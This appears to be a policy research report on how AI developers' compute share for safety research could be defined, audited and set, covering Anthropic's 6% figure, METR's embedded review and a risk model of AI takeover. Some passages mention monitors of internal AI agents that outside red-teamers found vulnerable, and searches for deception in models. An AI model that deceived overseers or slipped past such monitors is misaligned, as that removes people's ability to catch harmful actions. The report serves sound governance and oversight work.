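To verify a developer's safety share, an auditor would have to decide which projects count as safety research and then confirm how much compute they used. Many projects are easy to classify, such as a new method for training better programming models, which is clearly not safety research. But a lot of work is harder to classify, and it may use more compute than the projects that are clearly about safety.

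### Work that could count either way

| Kind of work | Case for calling it safety research | Case for calling it capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | The model is less likely to do something its developer did not intend | Customers get a more useful product |
| Interpretability | Researchers may find signs of deception inside the model | Engineers who understand a model better may be able to train a stronger one |
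| Evaluations | The developer may discover a dangerous ability before release | The scores show engineers which training methods work best |
| Oversight tools, such as an AI system that reviews another system's code | People can catch harmful actions they would otherwise miss | The reviewer's ratings can be used to train more capable models |
| Safety experiments that need a more capable model | Some failures may appear only in stronger models | The company has to build the stronger model first |

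To classify a project as safety or capability research, an auditor often needs to know how the company used the results. A company that tests a model's hacking skills just before release, to decide whether the model is too dangerous to sell, is doing safety research. If it runs the same code every night during training and keeps whichever settings score highest, it is doing capability research.

The researchers' intentions don't settle the question either, because they are easy to state and hard to check.

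### Where Westover and Sheffield draw the line

Westover and Sheffield wrote their definition of capability activities for laws or voluntary commitments that would limit how much compute companies use to improve AI. They wanted a definition under which cutting capability compute would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies changed or redescribed their work to avoid the label. They also wanted it simple enough for reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to apply it.

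Counting everything an AI company does as a capability activity would meet all these aims. Westover and Sheffield chose a narrower definition so that companies could use their remaining compute to improve safety. They also saw a benefit in giving outsiders access to models, since this spreads power and information about what the models can do.

Their definition therefore exempts "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development." Westover and Sheffield suggest removing one or both exemptions if they prove too hard to apply. The capability total could then include safety research because auditors had trouble identifying it, and nobody could use that total to calculate a safety share.

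Westover and Sheffield count doubtful cases as capability research because wrongly exempting a project would allow more of the progress they want to slow. They worry less about how to classify work that uses little compute, since its label hardly affects the total. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for their definition to identify exactly which projects will make AI more capable.

Dean and Larsen's proposal is similarly strict but leaves some room for interpretation. They count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, yet they define non-capability R&D as work with "minimal" side benefits for capabilities. Under the stricter wording, an interpretability project that taught engineers anything useful would count as capability research. Dean and Larsen say the exact definition isn't that important as long as companies can't use exempt compute for work that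 greatly improves capabilities. That is reasonable for a limit on capability research, which is a large category, but less reasonable for a safety share, which could double if a few projects were reclassified.

Anthropic's 6% safety share also leaves out mixed-purpose work, which makes the estimate conservative. Westover and Sheffield, by contrast, wanted to ensure that no important capability research escaped a limit. They also exempt narrow product development, which Anthropic would have no reason to count as safety research.

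Strict rules for what counts as safety compute have a drawback when capability compute is limited. They count mixed-purpose safety projects as capability research, so a company close to the limit could stay under it by canceling such a project.

### Three projects under two rules

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of R&D compute, of which 79 go to work that is clearly capability research and 4 to work that is clearly safety research. The other 17 units go to three projects:

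- One team uses 6 units to train a model to follow its developer's instructions more reliably.
- An interpretability team uses 1 unit to look for signs of deception in a model the company has already released.
- An oversight team wants to know whether its monitoring tool would work on a stronger model than the company has. It uses 9 units to train such a model and 1 unit to test the tool.

Work counts as safety research under a strict rule only if its benefits for capabilities are minimal, and under a loose rule if improving safety is one of its main purposes.

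| Work | Compute used | Counted as safety, strict rule | Counted as safety, loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear safety research | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Instruction following | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training the stronger model | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Testing the monitoring tool | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety share of R&D compute | | 6% | 21% |

The company could report either percentage without misstating how much compute any project used. Most of the difference comes from training the stronger model, and the right label for that training may depend on how the company later uses the model. If the company uses it only for safety tests, there is a good case for counting the 9 units as safety research. If the company also releases it as a product six months later, the earlier safety share will look too high.

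A developer could avoid choosing between the rules by reporting mixed-purpose work separately. This company would then report 6% for safety research, 15% for mixed-purpose work and 79% for capability research. Readers could apply whichever rule suited their question and see if the company started moving projects between categories.

### How a verified disclosure would work

The AI Futures Project has proposed verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular reports by developers on how they use their compute, checked by outside auditors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development would need them, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored compute to break the rules. Dean and Larsen describe how the system might work.

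The company would first log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would give the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for R&D jobs would also identify the code and data used. Entries for inference would record which model ran and how much text it processed. They would also include the transcript, unless the company had agreed not to keep the customer's data, and show whether any of the customer's conversations were later used in training.

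The log would also link related jobs. The entry for an experiment that an AI agent launched would identify the agent, and the entry for a monitoring job would identify the work that the job monitored. These links matter more as agents do more of the research.

Next, the company would convert hours on different chips into a single unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. This can change safety research's measured share considerably. Suppose safety researchers use 100,000 hours on H100s, while everyone else uses 900,000 hours on newer chips that do 2.5 times as much work per hour. Safety research uses 10% of the chip-hours but only 4.3% of the computing power (100,000/2,350,000). Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios, which would let outsiders redo this calculation.

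AI systems and human reviewers would then classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen's capability category includes:

- experiments to improve algorithms and data
- generating or filtering training data
- training more capable models
- internal inference that supports any of this work

Internal inference would probably be the hardest to classify, since it ranges from safety evaluations to the practice attempts models make during reinforcement learning.

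The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle. Idle chips leave no entries in the job log, so an auditor needs this estimate to reconcile the log with the number of chips the company has.

The company would then publish the results, its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also briefly describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category had gone to capability research, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If the share were 2%, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognize the mistake from the brief description.

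Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see follows the allocation the company claims and that the company isn't using other compute the auditor can't see. Lifland considers publication desirable but not strictly necessary, since an auditor could enforce a limit using private records. But people outside the company would need the report to be published to know the company's safety share.

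Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports somewhere that false statements carry a penalty. They expect that companies would then check their figures more carefully, because chief executives and directors would want to be sure they weren't lying. But executives might still lie, or staff might mislead them. Teams might also come to describe their work more favorably without meaning to deceive anyone. In each case, work would be misclassified or compute would go unrecorded.

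### What a 6% error means for a small share

Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to get around it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but this is a forecast for a proposed system. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

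If the 6% means six percentage points of all compute, an error of that size would matter little for capability research. Dean and Larsen's invented company uses 64% of its compute for capability R&D, so the true figure would be between 58% and 70%, and capability research would still be by far the company's largest use of compute. But the company uses only 4% of its compute for non-capability R&D, so the possible error is larger than that whole category.

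Anthropic's safety share would have the same problem. If safety research used about 3% of the company's total compute, an error of six percentage points would be twice as large as the share itself.

A company could mislabel about as much work when its safety category is small as when it is large, so it would be unwise to assume that the error shrinks with the safety share. If the 6% is a relative error, though, a reported share of 4% would be wrong by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

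Mislabeling capability research as safety distorts a company's reported safety share much more than leaving the same amount of capability research out of the report. Suppose a company reports 100 units of R&D compute, including 6 for safety. If it also used 6 unrecorded units for capability research, its true safety share would be 5.7% (6/106), close to the reported 6%. If the 6 units it labeled as safety were really used for capability research, its true share would be zero.

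An auditor checking whether a company overstates its safety share could concentrate on the projects the company labels as safety research. This would take much less work than accounting for every chip, and the auditor might be able to examine all the large projects instead of a sample. A claim to spend at least 6% of R&D compute on safety may be easier to verify than a promise to limit capability research. Finding safety work the company had left out would be harder, because the auditor would have to search the other 94% of R&D compute.

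### What outside evaluators have checked

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access." Anthropic expects these evaluators to monitor its compute allocation. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

METR's assessment of AI R&D at Anthropic shows some of what this kind of access allows. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

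The plan originally included a check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR reached any conclusion. METR's assessment therefore does not verify the 6% figure.

Bot Mutiny gives no reason for the decision. Anthropic may have wanted METR to spend its limited time on the main question, so the decision is not good evidence that the 6% figure is wrong. But it means that the evaluators best placed to check the figure did not do so.

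*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's access exceeded its expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, but not over the redactions.

METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the items Anthropic withheld included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

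METR used the private version of an Anthropic report to add important context to one of the company's public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

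METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagrees with part of the company's risk assessment. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A similar review of the safety share could be useful even if the auditor never published the underlying records, because it could tell readers whether the 6% depended on a few doubtful classifications.

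Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't do this job. Gyges considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic, and points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

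METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that these ties did not stop it from criticizing the company. The criticism about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end the check of its compute allocation, whereas a bank can't stop its regulator from examining its loans.

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems), also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found several vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems. The test did not measure how much compute went to safety.

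In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI does not appear to have published a safety share for them to check, and no outside evaluator appears to have verified one at any frontier developer.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect their models from theft. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law does not require them to disclose how much compute they use for safety research, their safety budget or the size of their safety team.

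Dean and Larsen suggest that companies could start by putting their compute disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, so a developer might face a penalty for misreporting its compute there. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would pay for about 13 minutes of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to move as soon as possible to financial reports or to regulations with stronger penalties.

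The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a compute figure, but not one that would show the share used for safety. Developers of general-purpose models must document the computing resources used to train each model and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. This requirement does not cover how they divide their research compute. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the act does not set a budget for this work.

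Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree that their management will oversee whether the people responsible for managing serious risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. The code does not set a minimum or require companies to publish the amount. The European Commission can ask developers for information it needs to check whether they are complying with the AI Act, so it might be able to obtain unpublished compute figures.

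Amodei has since proposed principles for new AI legislation, which include testing, auditing, and embedded evaluators with employee-like access (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A law based on these principles could stop a developer from canceling a check partway through, but evaluators would still need a mandate to examine how the company divides its compute.

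## Models and proposals for how large the share should be

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, sets no minimum share of compute for safety research. The laws in California and the European Union do not set one either. Outside researchers have proposed several targets, mostly based on judgment or analogy. Gan has also built a model to calculate what extra safety compute might achieve and who should give it up.

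### The proposed targets

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that safety research was lagging and urged companies to put at least one-third of their AI R&D spending into safety and ethical use. The one-third figure is a judgment about priorities. It covers staff costs and ethical use as well as safety compute, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is safety research's share of the company's R&D compute in July 2026. If Anthropic applied the target to its R&D compute alone, safety research would need more than five times that share.

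The LessWrong post by ptd bases its 25% target on nuclear power plants, where ptd estimates that safety often makes up at least 20% to 30% of capital costs. The target is the midpoint of that range. Companies would have to reach it by the time their models scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale for comparing AI models on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

To link the score to danger, ptd compares the worst nuclear disaster, which did about $700 billion of damage, with a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which did about $3 billion to $6 billion. Ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. On those figures, AI could do as much damage as the nuclear disaster at a score between 203 and 208, which presumably explains the 205. Ptd admits that the doubling rule is inaccurate and that 25% would not be enough at that level, but wants companies to set a precedent.

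The nuclear comparison is weak evidence for a research target. Much of a plant's safety spending goes to containment buildings and backup systems that engineers already know how to build, so it resembles spending on safeguards rather than research. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much research a company needs when nobody yet knows how to make its product safe.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed requiring US companies to use minimum shares of their compute for serving customers and for "transparent" safety research, with nearly all of the research code and results published. The minimums might be, for example, 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research and everything else. The government would adjust both percentages after measuring how quickly models were improving.

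In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a 15% cap on capability research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to set up a more lasting policy.

| Proposal | What it limits | Total | Basis |
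|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, at least one-third | Safety and ethical use | AI R&D budgets | Judgment |
| ptd, 25% | Safety compute | Company's compute | Analogy with nuclear plants |
| AI Futures Project, at least 25% | Published safety research | All compute | Judgment |
| AI Futures Project, at least 70% | Serving customers | All compute | Judgment |
| Dean and Larsen, at most 15% | Capability research | All compute | Judgment, with a rough estimate of the delay |

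### What a cap on capability research would do

A simple calculation also gives a delay of about a year for the 15% cap. Dean and Larsen's invented company starts with 66 of its 100 units of compute going to capability research, including compute for customer conversations that it later uses in training. The cap cuts this to 15 units. If the company's total compute grows fourfold each year, 15% of the total reaches 66 units after about 13 months. This is only a rough check, because the pace of research also depends on how capable the company's AI systems are and what researchers have already discovered.

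The cap would not guarantee any extra compute for safety research. In an example on Dean and Larsen's website, capability work's share falls from 66% to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to customers, 7 to safeguards and 7 to non-capability R&D.

Non-capability R&D therefore rises from 4% of all compute to 11%. Its share of R&D compute rises much more, from 5.9% (4/68) to 36.7% (11/30), mostly because capability research shrinks. A company could exceed the one-third target this way without tripling its safety compute.

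There is some evidence that limiting compute may slow research less than its proponents hope. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute developers needed to come up with each of 36 improvements in training methods used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The compute needed for the most demanding improvements doubled each year, but Barnett still doubted that compute caps alone would have much effect. Dean and Larsen's cap is broader, since it also covers training the models and the AI agents that help with research.

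Another way to slow research is to make companies wait before using new models for AI R&D. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps on R&D compute to be about as good as such delays, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap takes effect immediately while a delay may work better in the long run. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* instead recommends several limits on R&D compute that change over time, along with a tax on deploying more capable models.

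### How Gan's model works

Gan asks whether a company that wants more compute for safety research should take it from customers or from capability research. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period," which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

**The split.** All compute goes to one of three uses:

x + s + i = 1

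The company starts by giving 50% of its compute to capability research (the share x), 5% to safety research (s) and 45% to customers (i). Safety therefore starts with 9% of R&D compute (5/55), more than the 6% Anthropic reported. Total compute, K, doubles every six months.

**Capability.** Progress depends on how much compute capability research gets and how capable the company's models already are:

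pace of progress = φ × √(x × K)

The term φ rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models do research faster. The speed of capability research scales with the square root of its share, so halving that share slows the research by about 29%. Because compute keeps growing in the meantime, a company that halved the share at the start would finish only 4.1 months late.

**Safety knowledge.** Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by:

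0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

At the starting safety share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. For instance, a company might learn by studying models its customers already use. The other half depends on dedicated compute and has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share only doubles that part of the learning.

**Danger.** Gan considers one kind of catastrophe, a permanent loss of human control over AI. The danger in any month is:

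(h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

The term h is the risk from having AI at the current level of capability, and k is the risk from each step to a higher level. Both are larger for more capable models, and safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. At the starting share, the company learns enough to halve the risk about every eight months, relative to what it would be without that knowledge. Adding up the risk over the whole takeoff period gives H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

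Gan looks for the split that minimizes H within two limits. The split can't delay any capability by more than 12 months, a limit that represents a rival that could catch up. In the main case, customers can lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. The value of those services depends on the square root of the compute customers get, multiplied by the quality of the models.

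If the company takes all the extra compute from customers and keeps the shares constant, they lose:

1 − √(i / 45%)

An 11.5% loss brings customers down to 35.2% of compute. Capability research still has 50%, which leaves 14.8% for safety.

### Who should give up the compute

Moving compute from customers to safety research immediately reduces the services they receive but doesn't delay any capabilities. Taking the compute from capability research instead slows the company down, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before dangerous capabilities arrive. It also exposes the company to the danger at each capability level for longer, and customers have to wait for better models.

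Slowing capability research may also hurt customers by delaying the end of the takeoff period, when the company no longer needs that research and can use the chips to serve them instead. The more of those chips customers can use, the more they lose from the delay.

Gan compares how much danger each choice removes for the services it costs. The company should take compute from capability research if:

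(danger removed / services lost) from cutting research > (danger removed / services lost) from cutting customers

The table compares the effects of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety, starting from the split of 50%, 14.8% and 35.2%. H measures danger, and Gan's index measures services.

| Source of the extra compute | Danger removed | Services lost | Danger removed per unit of services |
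|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can't use any of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Compute for safety research should come from customers if they can eventually use all the freed chips, and from capability research if they can't use any. The two sources are equally good when customers would end up with 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period. This threshold rises if customers have already given up more, because each further cut hurts them more. Once they have lost about 30% of their services, the next unit of compute should come from capability research even if customers could eventually use every freed chip.

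### What extra safety compute achieves in the model

In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% for the whole period cuts that chance to 57.7%. The company can cut it to 51.0%, with no further loss of services to customers, by using more safety compute early on and less later.

The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute going to safety, then lowers the share in stages, returning to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Knowledge gained early reduces the danger from everything that comes later. Customers also lose less at the start, when the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips.

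If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 13.8%. The only change Gan makes is to scale all the danger down, so H falls by about 49% in both cases and the second case isn't a separate test of the policy.

The result also depends on how much customers are willing to lose. The next table shows the 75% scenario if capability research keeps 50% of compute.

| Services customers lose | Constant safety share | Chance of catastrophe, constant share | Chance of catastrophe, more safety compute early |
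|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | — |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

The 14.8% safety share depends on the 11.5% limit, which Gan chose, so it isn't necessarily the right share. Someone more worried about catastrophe could use the same model to support a share twice as large.

Gan's equations also give rough estimates of how much the proposed targets would reduce customers' services and delay the company. With a constant 25% safety share, customers would lose about 25% of their services during the takeoff period if all the extra compute came from them. Under the AI Futures Project's example minimums, capability research would get at most 5% of compute. If it fell to 5% at the start and stayed there, the company would finish about 15 months late, exceeding Gan's 12-month limit. Capping capability research at 15% would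 delay the company by about seven months, or nine if that research had started with 66% of compute instead of 50%. Dean and Larsen estimate a longer delay of a year, but their cap would start in January 2027, which may not be when Gan's takeoff period starts.

### When safety research also advances capability

Gan tests the effect of mixed-purpose work by assuming that each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as 0.2 units of capability research. This test uses only constant shares, so its results can't be compared with the 51% above.

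With a 14.5% safety share taken from customers, the chance of catastrophe rises slightly, from 58.1% to 58.7%. But better models arrive sooner, so customers lose fewer services. A regulator who knew about the side effect could have required more safety compute for the same loss of services, reducing the chance of catastrophe to about 53.2%.

Gan also considers a regulator who must choose the shares before knowing how safety research works. In the main case, not knowing how safety research affects capability makes the outcome up to 5.9 percentage points worse. In the ten scenarios where safety research doesn't advance capability, not knowing the details makes the outcome at most 0.15 points worse.

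That makes mixed-purpose work look like a chance to do more safety research, but only because Gan's regulator can make the company use the gain for safety. A company free to choose might use it to release better models earlier.

### What Gan measured and what Gan assumed

Most of the model's inputs are judgments or assumptions.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | Doubles every six months | Assumed, though Anthropic's quarterly compute spending rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026 |
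| Starting split | 50% capability research, 5% safety, 45% customers | Assumed, with Anthropic's disclosures for comparison |
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Chance of catastrophe with much stricter safety rules | 40% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Extra learning from extra safety compute | Square-root returns on half of the learning | Assumed |

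For the 25% case, Gan uses a forecasting group's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. Gan also cites surveys with median estimates of 5% to 10%, and at those levels the same policy reduces risk by far fewer percentage points.

The most important unknown is how much a unit of compute improves safety. Gan gets the 0.086 in the safety equation by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would produce the fall from 75% to 40%. That is a judgment about what researchers could do with more time. To turn it into a claim about compute, Gan also assumes square-root returns, without estimating them from experiments.

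Gan's results depend heavily on how productive safety research is assumed to be. If it is half as productive as Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 93.5%, and a 14.5% safety share cuts it by about 5 points instead of 17. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the same share cuts the chance from 97.9% to 96.8%. At one and a half times the assumed productivity, it cuts the chance from 51.1% to 30.7%.

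The benefit of a larger safety share also depends on how quickly returns diminish. With square-root returns (an exponent of 0.5), a 14.8% safety share speeds up learning by 36% compared with a 5% share. With an exponent of 0.2, the speedup would be only 12%, and slowing capability research would usually make more sense.

Whether extra safety compute should come from customers or capability research also depends on how much compute capability research already has. Gan finds that capability research should give up the compute whenever it starts with more than 64%, even if customers could later use every freed chip. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research. However, the 73% includes free users and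 some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

Gan's threshold also depends on how quickly extra compute becomes less valuable to customers. The threshold rises from 63.5% to 240% if the value falls off faster, with an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and drops to 43% if the exponent is 0.75. Since customers can't have more than 100% of compute, an exponent of 0.25 makes capability research the better source of compute in every case. Gan presents the results as what follows from one scenario, and they are more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for choosing a percentage.

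### Objections to fixed shares

Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on compute are popular because they are easy to measure, but that they also seem fairly easy to game. A company could meet a minimum or stay under a cap by labeling capability research "safety research". It could also run that research on outside computers that auditors don't know about, which is why Lifland wants verified disclosures first.

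To discourage companies from relabeling capability research as safety research, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring them to publish their safety code and results. Competitors could then copy any valuable capability research a company put in that category, so auditors would not need to decide whether each project counted as safety. Westover and Sheffield instead count doubtful work as capability research.

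Publication would discourage a company from hiding its best ideas in the safety category, but it could expose safety work that would help competitors or attackers. The AI Futures Project would allow limited exceptions, which companies might try to stretch. Publication also wouldn't stop a company from filling its quota with experiments that neither help competitors nor make AI safer.

Giving safety research a larger share can waste compute. In Gan's model, raising the share from 5% to 25% uses five times as much compute but speeds up learning by only 62%. A fixed share also grows with the company's total compute, whether or not researchers have enough good experiments to run. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, had no methods ready to run at scale when the company made its 2023 pledge.

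The AI Futures Project proposes adjusting its compute minimums over time by measuring capabilities, which doesn't show whether safety researchers are using their compute well. Its preferred long-term policy addresses waste more directly by requiring companies to keep their risk, as assessed by outside experts, below a limit such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A company could then choose whichever mix of research, safeguards and delay worked best. The project acknowledges that the risk assessments would be subjective and would take longer to set up than compute minimums.

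Competitors who don't slow down are a problem for any company that does. Dean and Larsen argue that verified disclosures would help because companies could see whether their rivals were slowing down too. A law could bind every US developer, but not developers in China.

The AI Futures Project replies that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies learn from American models' outputs and could steal American algorithms. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If US developers used 15% of their compute for capability research and Chinese developers used 66%, the US would still have about twice as much for that work (1.35 units against 0.66, where China's total compute is 1 unit). The AI Futures Project's minimums would leave US developers 5%, which is less than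 China would have (0.45 units against 0.66).

Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. Under the 15% cap, four equal US companies would each have about 0.34 units, roughly half the 0.66 units of a single Chinese project.

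## Whether a low share shows neglect

People who treat a low safety share as a sign of neglect are making an argument with three steps:

1. Safety research gets a small share of a developer's compute.
2. A small share of compute means that the developer puts little effort into safety.
3. This effort is small relative to the problem, so more of it would do a lot of good.

Each step could be wrong even if the previous one is right.

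### Whether the share is small

The few available figures look small. Safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week, and OpenAI's former Superalignment team reportedly received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have published a comparable figure.

A low share doesn't by itself show neglect. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI used 9.6% of its 2024 R&D compute for final training runs, and nobody would conclude from this that OpenAI neglected the models it was about to release. Those runs may have had all the compute they needed, while experiments used the rest. To call 6% too little, we would need to know what safety researchers could have done with more.

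### What limits safety research

A company can put a lot of effort into safety without using many chips if its experiments are small, as many published safety experiments are. Delaney and colleagues point out that improving interpretability techniques doesn't require the largest models, which is one reason they think universities are well suited to this work.

Some safety researchers say they are mainly short of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, on Anthropic's alignment blog, that progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers" and that they have far too few people to pursue the research directions that excite them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also describes researchers' time as the bottleneck for fixing known problems, because someone has to propose a method, run the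 experiment, and check that the fix works in new situations without making the model less capable.

Lack of access to models also limits safety research. Anthropic has long held that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier AI systems. An outside researcher with plenty of chips might still be unable to study the models that matter most.

Time may also limit safety research. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei called for a slowdown so that safety measures could catch up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, they would improve as much during a six-month safety study as they previously would have in a year. Extra chips can speed up some studies, but not ones that depend on watching how people use a model over several months.

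Safety research may not have enough compute. The clearest of several signs is that OpenAI's Superalignment team asked for more and OpenAI's leaders refused. That team wanted to develop methods for much more capable models, so it may have needed more compute than most safety researchers do.

Researchers also choose projects that fit their budgets. If a team can get only a few chips, it will study small models, and its papers will make safety research seem to need little compute. The cost of published experiments therefore doesn't show what the researchers would have done with a larger budget.

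Methods that work on small models may also fail on large ones. Wen and colleagues took a promising method from their small-scale experiments and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Their best result was a half-point improvement, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the method poorly, and they did not try every version of it. Each such test on a large model needs far more compute than the original experiment.

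A shortage of staff can be a form of neglect, because companies decide how many safety researchers to hire. Suppose a company employs five safety researchers and gives them every chip they ask for. It would refuse no requests and still have a low safety share, and it could be putting too little effort into safety. If it had tried to hire fifty and found only five qualified people, neglect would be a less convincing explanation for the low share.

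In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) does blame the companies, saying that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. This is compatible with the statement in Wen and colleagues' study, which Benton also worked on, because a company that underinvests might have too few researchers for all its good ideas. Benton gives no figures for compute or staff, so the essay is evidence of how one well-placed researcher sees the incentives but doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

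A low share of compute is weak evidence of neglect when people do most of the research. It could mean that a company has few safety researchers, that it gives them too few chips, or that their work doesn't need many.

### When AI agents do the research

Automation makes the compute share a better measure of effort. Companies pay human researchers salaries and use compute only for their experiments, but when an AI agent does the research, running the agent also takes compute.

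Wen and colleagues tested this kind of research on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model has to supervise the training of a stronger one. It is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models a method recovered:

performance gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

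A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic, this cost about $18,000 for the agents and model training, or $22 for each hour an agent worked. The models in the experiment were tiny by frontier standards, with roughly half a billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

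The agents did better when each started in a different direction. Without this guidance, they soon converged on a few similar ideas. Their best method also worked on math and coding problems, but another promising method failed on coding.

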